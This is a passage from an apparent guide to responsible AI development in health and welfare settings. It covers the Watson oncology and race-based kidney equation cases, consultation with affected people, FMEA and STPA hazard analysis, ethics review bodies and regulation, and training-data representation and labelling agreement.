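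In one example, Watson recommended a treatment that included the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. The hospital said it believed this was a test, not advice about a real patient, and the presentations mentioned no harm to patients.

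The hospital said that the project had begun with historical records, but that these did not always reflect the newest standards of care. Invented patients could reflect those standards and cover a wider range of treatments. But an invented patient has only the complications its author thinks of, so the team still needs to test the system on real records that its experts did not write.

IBM and its partners published studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors, but Norden told colleagues that their design made negative findings unlikely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review that includes 26 studies of Watson, reports agreement with hospital teams ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get.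 *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* describes research in which regional guidelines explained many of the disagreements in Thailand, and cost was the main reason in China. An oncologist from either country could have warned IBM about this before the software went on sale there.

Norden proposed two remedies. One was to add more cases, with minimum numbers based on statisticians' advice. The other was to start from standard guidelines, adapt them to each country, and label the New York hospital's own preferences so that doctors elsewhere could recognise them. IBM told STAT that it had since added national guidelines for several cancers.

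### The kidney equation

American kidney specialists had widely accepted the standard equation for kidney function, so asking more hospitals might not have exposed the problem with it. Because the equation is a published formula rather than a machine-learning model, the effect of one expert assumption is easy to follow.

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, so doctors use the amount in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys filter. A lower estimate means worse kidney function. The 2009 equation used creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was black.

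The factor came from the studies behind the equation, in which black participants' measured kidney function was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The usual explanation was that black people have more muscle. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces this claim to an earlier equation from 1999, whose developers cited studies with poor samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. Staff in the 1999 research assigned participants' race themselves, probably by looking at their skin. Neither equation included muscle mass or diet, and the later one performed poorly in several African populations.

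In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. Suppose a black patient's result is 18 before the adjustment:

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

The patient qualifies at 18 but not at 20.9. The adjustment also kept any other black patient from qualifying if their unadjusted result was between about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) and 20. Mohottige and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,658 black patients in which removing the factor brought them to the threshold 1.9 years sooner.

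In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force that included patients. Over ten months, it compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and heard testimony from patients, clinicians and community members. People who wanted to keep race in the calculation feared that lower estimates for black patients would lead doctors to give them too little chemotherapy or deny them metformin, a diabetes drug. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race, along with wider use of cystatin C, a substance in the blood that indicates kidney function.

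Removing race reduced accuracy. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in black people and overestimate it in others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes research in which leaving race out of creatinine equations increased their errors, but race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. This suggests that race was standing in for something unmeasured about creatinine. When an expert proposes race as an input, a team should ask what it stands for and whether they can measure that directly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of other specialties that have moved away from using race.

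A new equation did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out the remedy adopted by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national transplant rules. It required hospitals to find the black patients on their lists whom the old calculation had delayed and apply to have their waiting time backdated. Hospitals had a year from 5 January 2023 to do this.

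More than 21,000 patients regained waiting time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the median gain was 1.7 years and that black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the policy change, then levelled off. The research compared rates before and after the policy, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. While 109 regained waiting time, 104 could not because they lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died. Anyone who builds an expert's assumption into a system should therefore keep the original measurements, so that others can recalculate the results if the assumption is wrong.

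### What affected people know

A development team may rely on imagining how a patient or a benefit claimant would see its system. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well people do this. They asked 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, to choose between a public servant who would decide a claim in eight weeks and an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections, with the figures varied across 36 versions. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others as they thought the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

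Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. In a second experiment, with 1,462 people in Britain, Dong and colleagues paid participants for accurate guesses, but non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed benefits in the past or knew someone who did. A developer who was once on benefits is therefore not a safe substitute for current claimants.

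*Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' parent organisation, the Max Planck Society, describes the result as non-recipients overestimating recipients' trust in AI. The scale measured only whether people would let AI decide a claim. The errors were also modest, and in the American experiment claimants misjudged non-claimants too, by 4.8 points. An ordinary opinion poll would still hide the disagreement. Claimants made up 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was about 4.7 points above the claimants' own (79% of the 5.9-point gap between the two groups).

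In a third experiment, Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared about false rejections almost as much as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much weight. A team that assumed people in need of money mainly want a quick answer could wrongly accept more false rejections in exchange for speed.

### Using a language model instead

Language models make it easy to simulate experts and affected people. The chatbot team used them to simulate the lecturer, to generate dialogues imitating the consultants, and to rate answers in place of experts who had no time. The team also had a model assess the simulated lecturer's questions, which it rated good to excellent. Those ratings are weak evidence that real lecturers ask such questions, because both models may share the same blind spots.

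A team can test a model that stands in for claimants much as Dong and colleagues tested people. The team asks the model to answer a set of questions as a claimant would, puts the same questions to real claimants, and subtracts one set of answers from the other. It should do this separately for each group that matters, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. It should also include questions on which claimants and other people disagree, because a model that repeats the majority view will do well on the rest.

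Even an untested simulation can help a team find confusing questions before taking up anyone's time. The team should not use it to decide what claimants want or whether a treatment is safe. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts review and refine synthetic examples over time.

### Consultation without power

Asking real people does not guarantee that anyone will act on their answers. Critics call it "participation washing" when a company holds meetings with claimants, changes nothing, and then cites the meetings as evidence that its system is fair.

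One reply is to give affected people a formal role in decisions. *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Anna Lenhart, takes the US Food and Drug Administration as its model. The agency recruits and trains patients to take part in its oversight of drugs, including how companies design trials, what the trials measure, and how to weigh risks against benefits. Its officials came to value patients' knowledge after people with AIDS pressed to have their experience considered. Lenhart wants similar representatives to help government agencies choose AI systems and set standards for them.

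According to the memo, even the drug regulator's program has struggled to make participation accessible and avoid exploitation. A drug company needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug, but many AI systems need no such approval, so a representative consulted on one may have no decision to influence.

In the kidney case, Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient, served on the transplant network's kidney committee while it was developing the waiting-time correction. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* quotes her as wanting the policy to be fair to every African American affected by the old one. Her seat put her among the people writing the rules, though it does not prove that she changed the outcome.

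A company can do something similar on a smaller scale. Before it consults anyone, it can list the decisions that are still open and say who will make them. It can give affected people a vote on some of these, such as how many extra false rejections would be too many. Later, it can publish what they asked for and what the team changed. If every decision is already final, the company should tell people it is informing them, not consulting them. Affected people will have the most influence if some of them also take part in the ethical review that can stop the project.

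## Listing possible harms and holding an ethical review before building

Before reviewers can examine a project's likely harms, somebody has to list them. Safety engineers have long made such lists for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants, and two of their methods now appear in work on AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work out how each step of a system could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they work out how people and machines that control one another could cause harm, even if every part works as designed.

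### Scoring the failures of a symptom checker

Suppose a company plans a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps of an FMEA, which for the chatbot would look like this:

1. List what the system has to do, such as ask about symptoms, judge urgency and give advice.
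2. For each task, write down the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Describe the cause and score its likelihood from 1 to 10.
5. Describe how anyone would notice the failure in time and score detectability from 1 to 10, where 10 means that almost nobody would.
6. Multiply the three scores and deal with the highest results first.

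The first failure in the table below really happened, but the scores are invented for illustration. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* reports that one model recommended drinking plenty of water in response to a question about a sudden weight gain of 5 kg with swelling in both legs. These can be signs of heart failure, and heart-failure patients in this condition need to limit fluids.

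| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells someone with signs of heart failure to drink more water | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Sends someone with a cold to the emergency department | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 |
| Gives vaguer advice to people who write in poor English | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |

If the company ranked the harms by the product of their scores, it would deal with needless hospital trips before advice that could kill someone. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why the multiplication is invalid. It treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, but the scores are ranks, so they show only that 8 is worse. The three scales also allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, so very different risks often tie.

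The effect of a one-point disagreement also depends on which score it concerns. If a colleague raises the heart-failure error's likelihood from 3 to 4, its product rises by 72 and it moves well ahead of the needless trips. If she raises its severity from 9 to 10 instead, the product rises by only 24.

In practice, a less severe failure can have a higher product of risk scores than a more severe one. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* gives an example from lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Coaching a patient's breathing when it was not needed had a severity of 5 and a product of 400, while overriding a failed check on the radiation dose had a severity of 9 and a product of 360. When staff scored 34 failures separately, their scores for half of them differed by more than five points on at least one scale, and they settled the final scores at a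 meeting. Such disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one person's judgement, but *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* relied on a single nurse to rate the severity of five chatbot errors.

The simplest remedy is to stop multiplying the scores. American and German car-industry bodies did this in their joint 2019 handbook, which uses a priority table that gives most weight to severity. The chatbot company could require action on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, and use the other two scores only to order the rest. It should also record the reasons beside the scores, because reviewers can challenge a reason more easily than a number.

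### When every part works

An FMEA is less suited to harm caused by interactions between parts. STPA starts with the losses to avoid, such as a patient dying because care came too late, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a patient staying at home when they need urgent care. The team then draws a diagram showing what each person or component controls and what information they get back. In the symptom checker, the chatbot advises the user, a filter checks the chatbot's messages, and a nurse reads the conversations the chatbot flags.

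Next, the team asks whether each action in the drawing could lead to harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, or too long or short. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. A filter meant to stop the chatbot making diagnoses could block the message "This may be a heart attack, call an ambulance". The user would see only an apology, even though the chatbot's answer was correct and the filter followed its rule.

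Finally, the team works out why this could happen. Perhaps the people who wrote the filter never saw an urgent message, and the nurse never sees a blocked one, so nobody learns of the problem. The team therefore requires that the filter let emergency advice through and that the nurse see whatever it blocks. The same questions apply to the people in the system. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* uses STPA to look for cases in which doctors rely too much on an AI system's output or misread it.

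Lists of possible harms grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. FMEA also takes time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight. They dropped the other eleven, seven of them for lack of time. A small company would do better to analyse the few decisions that could injure someone than to start a full analysis it might not finish.

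Both methods can find unfairness, although neither was designed to. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied them unaltered to AI image generators, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such systems. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. An FMEA of the six steps that filter the training data identified 22 possible failures, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The finished generator could then serve artists from those groups less well.

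The researchers found this by reading a published description of the filters, without examining a particular model. They did not check whether any real filter removes such words, but a list of harms is meant to give engineers questions like this to test.

### What the lists leave out

Shebl and colleagues compared two such lists with reported incidents. Two hospital teams in England had each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had foreseen the types of failure behind 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received, which was the most commonly reported kind of incident but was on neither team's list.

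Twenty-two reports is a small sample, and staff don't report every error. Still, both teams included people who knew the work, and both missed something ordinary. A team planning an AI system should therefore read incident reports and complaints about the existing process before it finishes its list of possible harms. The symptom-checker company, for example, could ask a telephone advice line which calls had gone badly.

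A second, independent analyst also helps. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapted a safety method to look for unfairness and applied it to hiring at a machinery company and a public university. Two analysts worked separately from a diagram of each hiring process, then compared their findings. Between them, they listed 15 hazards at the company and 14 at the university, but only seven of the company's hazards and six of the university's appeared on both analysts' lists.

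These overlaps allow a rough estimate of what both analysts missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one analyst finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

At the company, one analyst found nine hazards and the other found 13, with seven on both lists. The estimated total is therefore 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17, compared with the 15 they listed. At the university, the estimate is 9 × 11 / 6, or between 16 and 17, compared with 14 listed. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but obvious hazards are more likely to be on both lists. This makes the estimate too low, so the analysts probably missed more than two or three hazards in each case.

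Most of the hazards at the machinery company were unrelated to AI. Reviewers might tire as they read applications, some candidates might learn the screening questions in advance, and managers might write a job description around a person they already preferred. If the company trained a hiring program on its past decisions, it could build all of these problems into the program. The human-resources staff who checked the lists found the hazards relevant and most of the proposed remedies appropriate, though they expected obstacles such as cost. Three staff members across the two organisations gave feedback, and no applicants took part.

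### Getting help from a language model

Language models can produce a long list of harms in seconds. The tool *Farsight* shows developers news reports of related AI failures while they write instructions for a language model. It also has a language model suggest possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them. *Farsight* (2024) reports a test with 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers.

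Each participant first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then used the full tool, a lighter version or a written guide on a different task, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, people listed 2.42 more harms than at the start after using the full tool, 3.00 more after the lighter version and 0.14 fewer after the written guide.

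Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. The raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test therefore shows that people can learn to write longer lists, at least for the next few minutes, but it gives little information about whether the lists are better. Nobody built or changed a product as a result.

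How people thought about harms may matter more than how many they listed. Before using a tool, most participants began with how the software might fail, for instance by giving a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use it and for what. The language model's suggestions included uses that participants had not expected, such as a personnel department running job applicants' writing through a program meant to detect abusive comments. Participants could judge better than the model whether a suggestion made sense where they worked, though they disagreed about some. One suggestion was that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants thought this important, while others did not count it as a harm from the app at all.

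*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), a method from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, asks people to match kinds of bias with kinds of harm. It uses 40 short scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring, each describing one of five sources of bias, such as unrepresentative data or a poor proxy, from the viewpoint of a patient, an applicant, a developer or another party. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, answered the same questions.

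The most common answer for patients was damage to health and well-being, whatever the kind of bias, and for job applicants it was usually a lost opportunity. Both are sensible answers that a team could have guessed. It would be more useful to know whether different biases call for different precautions, but the evidence is thin. Tantalaki and colleagues tested eight combinations of field and affected party. The answers clearly varied with the kind of bias in one of them, harms to patients as a social group (*p* = 0.001). Four others passed a lenient threshold of 0.10, which about one test in ten would pass by chance.

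The students were also guessing about other people's lives. A few chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. Non-claimants misjudged what welfare claimants wanted, and the students' answers likewise can't replace those of patients and applicants.

Neither study directly compares the harms people find with those a model finds. Tantalaki and colleagues pooled GPT-4's answers with the students', and the *Farsight* participants chose from the model's suggestions. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems wise for people to write their own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't steer them, and then use the model to look for gaps. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes a group of medical physicists and software developers who did something similar for a radiotherapy planning system. They already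 had lists from earlier studies, and each person separately asked a model of their choice for failures that experts might have overlooked. They varied their instructions to get different answers.

### Who reviews the list, and what they can stop

A list of harms has little effect unless someone is accountable for it. Organisations assign this accountability in several ways, which differ most in what the reviewers can stop.

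| Form of review | Who decides | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board tied to research funding, as at Stanford University | A panel of academics from several fields | After the funder has judged a proposal's merit, before it pays | The grant |
| Ethicist inside the team | The team, with the ethicist's advice | Throughout the work | Nothing, unless the employer grants a veto |
| Company review of sensitive uses | A central office or senior managers | When a team reports a project | A sale or launch, if the review is binding |
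| Canada's directive on automated decisions | The government department, with Treasury Board approval for systems of the highest impact | At the start of design and again before use | The system's use |
| EU AI Act | The maker, and in some cases the user, under the supervision of national authorities | Before sale or first use | Sale or use, though authorities usually act afterwards |
| ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard | The organisation itself | Whenever the organisation chooses | Nothing by itself |

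**Stanford's Ethics and Society Review** requires applicants for certain Stanford grants to describe the risks their project poses to society and say what they will do about them. University ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, but usually do not consider how its results might affect everyone else. The review panel can ask for more work, and researchers get no money until they complete the process. This gives the panel strong influence before the work starts, but much less once the funder has paid out the grant.

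**An ethicist inside the team** sees decisions that no panel would hear about. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard (2025) argues for this arrangement, known as embedded ethics, in which ethicists work with developers for months. He has told teams, "We're not here to police you", which may make developers readier to admit doubts. It also means embedded ethics is not a full ethical review, because the ethicist may be unable to require anything. Tigard says it helps companies avoid redesigns and user complaints, but he offers no figures on outcomes. An ethicist who depends on the team's goodwill may also find it hard to tell colleagues to abandon their project. A company could use both, with an ethicist to help the team and a separate panel to decide.

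**Company reviews** vary widely. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Interviewees at four of the companies described formal ethics review teams or programmes. The people who assessed a system could not always act on what they found. Some reviews were also optional, which lets the teams with the most to hide avoid them.

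Microsoft requires an ethical review for what it calls sensitive uses. Its teams must report projects that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them, or threaten human rights. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a Californian police force that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, because it had concluded that errors would lead officers to detain innocent women and members of minorities too often. Companies choose which refusals to publicise, though, so such examples don't show how often a review stops a profitable project.

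An outside board can be more independent. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) describes one at Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology start-ups. Its members do not work for the start-ups they advise, and such a board can get access to a company's data and code under non-disclosure agreements. The start-ups consult it at three stages, to ask whether they are building the right system, whether they are building it in the right way, and whether it still works properly in use. Several people who wrote the paper worked for Digital Catapult, and one of them chaired the board.

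### Assessments required by law

An impact assessment is a structured written account of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Since 2020, **Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making** has required one from federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The requirements become stricter at each level, and at the higher levels they include outside peer review and a final decision by a human. The department must publish the results, so a journalist or a claimant can compare them with what the system does.

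This design is good in that the precautions follow from the answers, so a department cannot write a worrying assessment and then carry on as before. Its weakness is that the department answers the questionnaire about its own project.

**The EU AI Act** covers private companies too. It treats certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and many kinds of medical software. Anyone who sells such a system in the EU will have to:

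- run a continuing process to find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- check that the training data suit the purpose and examine them for bias
- keep technical documents and records of how the system operates
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- assess whether it meets the rules before selling it.

For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the maker carries out that last assessment itself. National authorities can later demand documents, order changes, impose fines or take a system off the market.

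Some organisations that use a high-risk system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authority, but do not have to wait for its approval. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software usually has no such duty, so the assessment depends on the maker, who knows less about the employer's applicants.

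These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence on whether they prevent harm. A company that starts developing a hiring program now will probably still be selling it when the duties begin, so it should already be recording why it chose its label.

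**ISO/IEC 42005**, published in 2025, is guidance for organisations anywhere on how to carry out an impact assessment, including when to do one, whom to consider and how to record the results. It is voluntary and makes only recommendations, but a buyer can make them binding by writing them into a contract. The hospital group, for example, could refuse to consider software whose maker has not assessed its effects on different groups of patients.

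### Does a review change what people build?

The Stanford panel has published one of the few evaluations of a working review. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) covers the panel's first year, when it examined 41 proposals for AI research and returned some for more work. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to include more kinds of people in the research, possible misuse, and whether datasets represented the right population. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

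The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for that 58% runs from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also describing their own behaviour to a panel they might face again. Even if every answer was accurate, the design changes may not have reduced harm. One researcher might have added a paragraph about privacy and another might have dropped a dangerous dataset, and both could truthfully say that the review had influenced them.

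*Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) examines what developers do when they are required to consider ethics. The study followed five teams of Finnish students who had ten weeks to design a futuristic product. Their course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics. The researchers interviewed the teams afterwards, but this was a case study with no comparison group.

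The method left a record of what each team had decided and why. Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that it also increased the students' sense of responsibility. It did not settle who would be accountable if the product hurt someone, and some teams passed that question to the user. All five teams criticised the method, and none planned to use it again. One said, "we only remembered it was there when we had already designed something". Several got more from talking among themselves, then filled in the nine steps to satisfy the course.

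Vakkuri and Kemell accept that another method might have worked as well. Much of the benefit may have come from requiring the discussion at all. In that case, a company should spend less effort choosing between methods and more on making sure the discussion is scheduled to take place before the design is settled. It should also expect these discussions to stop if managers no longer ask for them.

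A controlled experiment gives a less encouraging result. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of workplace dilemmas and told some of them to consider the code. Those told to consider it made much the same choices as the others.

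The experiment measured answers to written dilemmas, where most people can see that an ethical question is at stake. It did not test a review with the power to refuse approval, or a more specific prompt, such as reminding engineers about bias in the data they are working with. But it is evidence against simply circulating a code and assuming that developers will act on it. Morley and colleagues found a similar lack of evidence for ethics tools in general. They warn that a company may treat such a tool as a single test to pass, and then feel safer than it should.

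A funder with more proposals than its panel can discuss in depth could get better evidence by randomly assigning each one to a full review or only a written checklist. A year later, assessors who did not know which proposals had received a full review could check the designs for specific faults, such as a label that distorts one group's needs or a dangerous failure that nobody would notice. Fault counts would not measure injuries or unfair rejections, but they would be harder to influence than a survey of the people under review.

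A team can make its own review easier to check. For each serious harm on the list, it can record the change it will make, the person responsible, the date, and the result that would make it stop. The symptom-checker company might decide not to launch if the chatbot fails to recommend urgent care in any of 200 test cases written by emergency doctors. Even with no failures in 200 independent cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, at 95% confidence), or 15 missed emergencies in every thousand. The reviewers need to decide whether that rate is acceptable before they see the results, when nobody has a finished product to defend.

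## Collecting and labelling the training data

Once a team has chosen its label and its project has passed review, it still has to gather the records its model will learn from. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down which people the system will serve.
2. Compare the data with those people, group by group.
3. Ask domain experts and affected people why records are missing or skewed.
4. If people have to supply the labels, write the labelling instructions with domain experts.
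5. Have several people label the same cases, and measure how far they agree.
6. Document what the data contain and what they lack.

These steps suit datasets that people can inspect. Pretraining a language model takes far more text than developers can read, so they rely heavily on automatic filters.

### Comparing the data with the people served

Suppose the hospital group serves a city, some small towns and some remote villages, and has 4,000 patient records to use as training data. The figures below are invented.

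| Where patients live | Share of people served | Records | Share of records | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | 3,000 | 75% | 1.25 |
| Small towns | 25% | 800 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Remote villages | 15% | 200 | 5% | 0.33 |

The ratio is a group's share of the records divided by its share of the people served. Villagers have a ratio of one third, so they are underrepresented in the data.

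Researchers also use the representation rate, which divides a group's number of records by that of the largest group. In an example from *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025), 500 patients have a mild condition, 150 a moderate one and 250 a severe one, so the rate for the moderate group is 150 ÷ 500, or 0.3. The rate is 1 for every group only if all the groups are the same size, so it doesn't show whether the data match the people served. Even a perfect sample of the hospital group's patients would give villagers a rate of only 0.25.

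A proportional sample can still contain too few people from a small group, so the team should also set a minimum number of records for each group. With a minimum of 200, the moderate group in the example would be 50 records short.

Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide gaps. A dataset may have the right share of villagers and the right share of people over 80, but hardly any villagers over 80. Broad categories such as "other" can also hide small groups. Sometimes the team can't make the comparison because nobody recorded the characteristic or the law restricts collecting it.

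### Finding out why records are missing

The table shows that villagers are missing, but it doesn't show why. A blank blood test could mean that a doctor saw no need for one, that the patient couldn't get to the clinic, or that another hospital did the test and kept the result. In the first case the patient is probably healthier than average, and in the second perhaps sicker. A developer who fills every blank with the average result would be wrong about both patients. A nurse could have explained the difference to the developer.

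Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, describe how such gaps arise. People who struggle to reach health services leave fewer records, and those records are more often incomplete or inaccurate. Poorer hospitals may lack the money to prepare data for research. The paper cites a tool for detecting sudden kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data was imbalanced by sex.

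Complete records can be wrong too. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it in people with darker skin. Someone who knows the device could warn the team about this error, which counting records would not reveal.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa about problems with their data. All worked in fields where errors can hurt people or other living things, such as health, farming and wildlife conservation. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that compounds and does damage later in the project. Of the practitioners, 49 had experienced at least one cascade and 24 two or more.

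| Source of the cascade | Practitioners affected | Example or typical result |
|---|---|---|
| The real world is messier than the training data | 29 (54.7%) | Specks of dust on images defeat a model for eye disease |
| The team lacks domain knowledge | 23 (43.4%) | A model misses the places where poachers strike |
| The team and its partners have conflicting incentives | 17 (32.1%) | The team has to find a new source of data, or gives up |
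| Organisations document their data poorly | 11 (20.8%) | The team discards some or all of the data |

In the poaching case, an Indian team had already deployed its model when wildlife patrollers disputed its predictions. The team learned from them that most attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers were too few to cover every area, so a wrong prediction could draw them to one area and leave another open to poachers. Many teams in the study worked with domain experts, but mostly to collect data or sort out problems, not throughout the project.

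The eye-disease models failed because their training images were too clean. Cascades of this type took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always emerged after the system was in use. A few practitioners added poor-quality images to their training data so that the model would learn to handle them. A team that cleans its data should therefore ask the people who will use the system what poor-quality inputs look like in practice, and keep some examples of them in the training data.

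These percentages don't show how common cascades are across the industry, because they come from practitioners' own accounts and the researchers recruited partly through professional networks and personal contacts. Sambasivan and colleagues believe early action could have prevented most of the cascades. The interviews make that plausible, but the study had no comparison group of teams that acted early.

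### Writing labelling instructions

Some labels already exist in the records, but others need human judgement. The company building the symptom checker, for example, needs people to mark several thousand messages as urgent or not urgent. If it only tells them to "use common sense", one nurse may mark every mention of chest pain as urgent while another marks it as not urgent if the pain began after lifting boxes.

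The company can draft better instructions with emergency doctors and nurses. These should define "urgent" in terms of an action, such as needing to see a doctor within four hours. They should include examples close to the boundary, say what to do when a message leaves out something important, and allow the answer "can't tell". Two nurses then label the same 100 messages separately. Suppose these are the results:

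| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse A: urgent** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **Nurse A: not urgent** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The nurses agree on 85 messages (15 + 70), which sounds good. But most messages are not urgent, so two people who labelled at random in these proportions would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

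κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Nurse A marks 25% of messages as urgent and nurse B marks 20%, so by chance they would both say "urgent" 5% of the time (0.25 × 0.20) and both say "not urgent" 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.80). That makes *p*ₑ 0.65:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The nurses achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each nurse had marked half the messages as urgent and they had still agreed on 85, kappa would have been 0.70. Because kappa depends on the proportion of messages marked urgent, a team shouldn't compare kappas from datasets where that proportion is very different.

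To measure agreement among more than two labellers, researchers use statistics such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that these two give nearly the same value on a large dataset if the labels are simple categories and none are missing.

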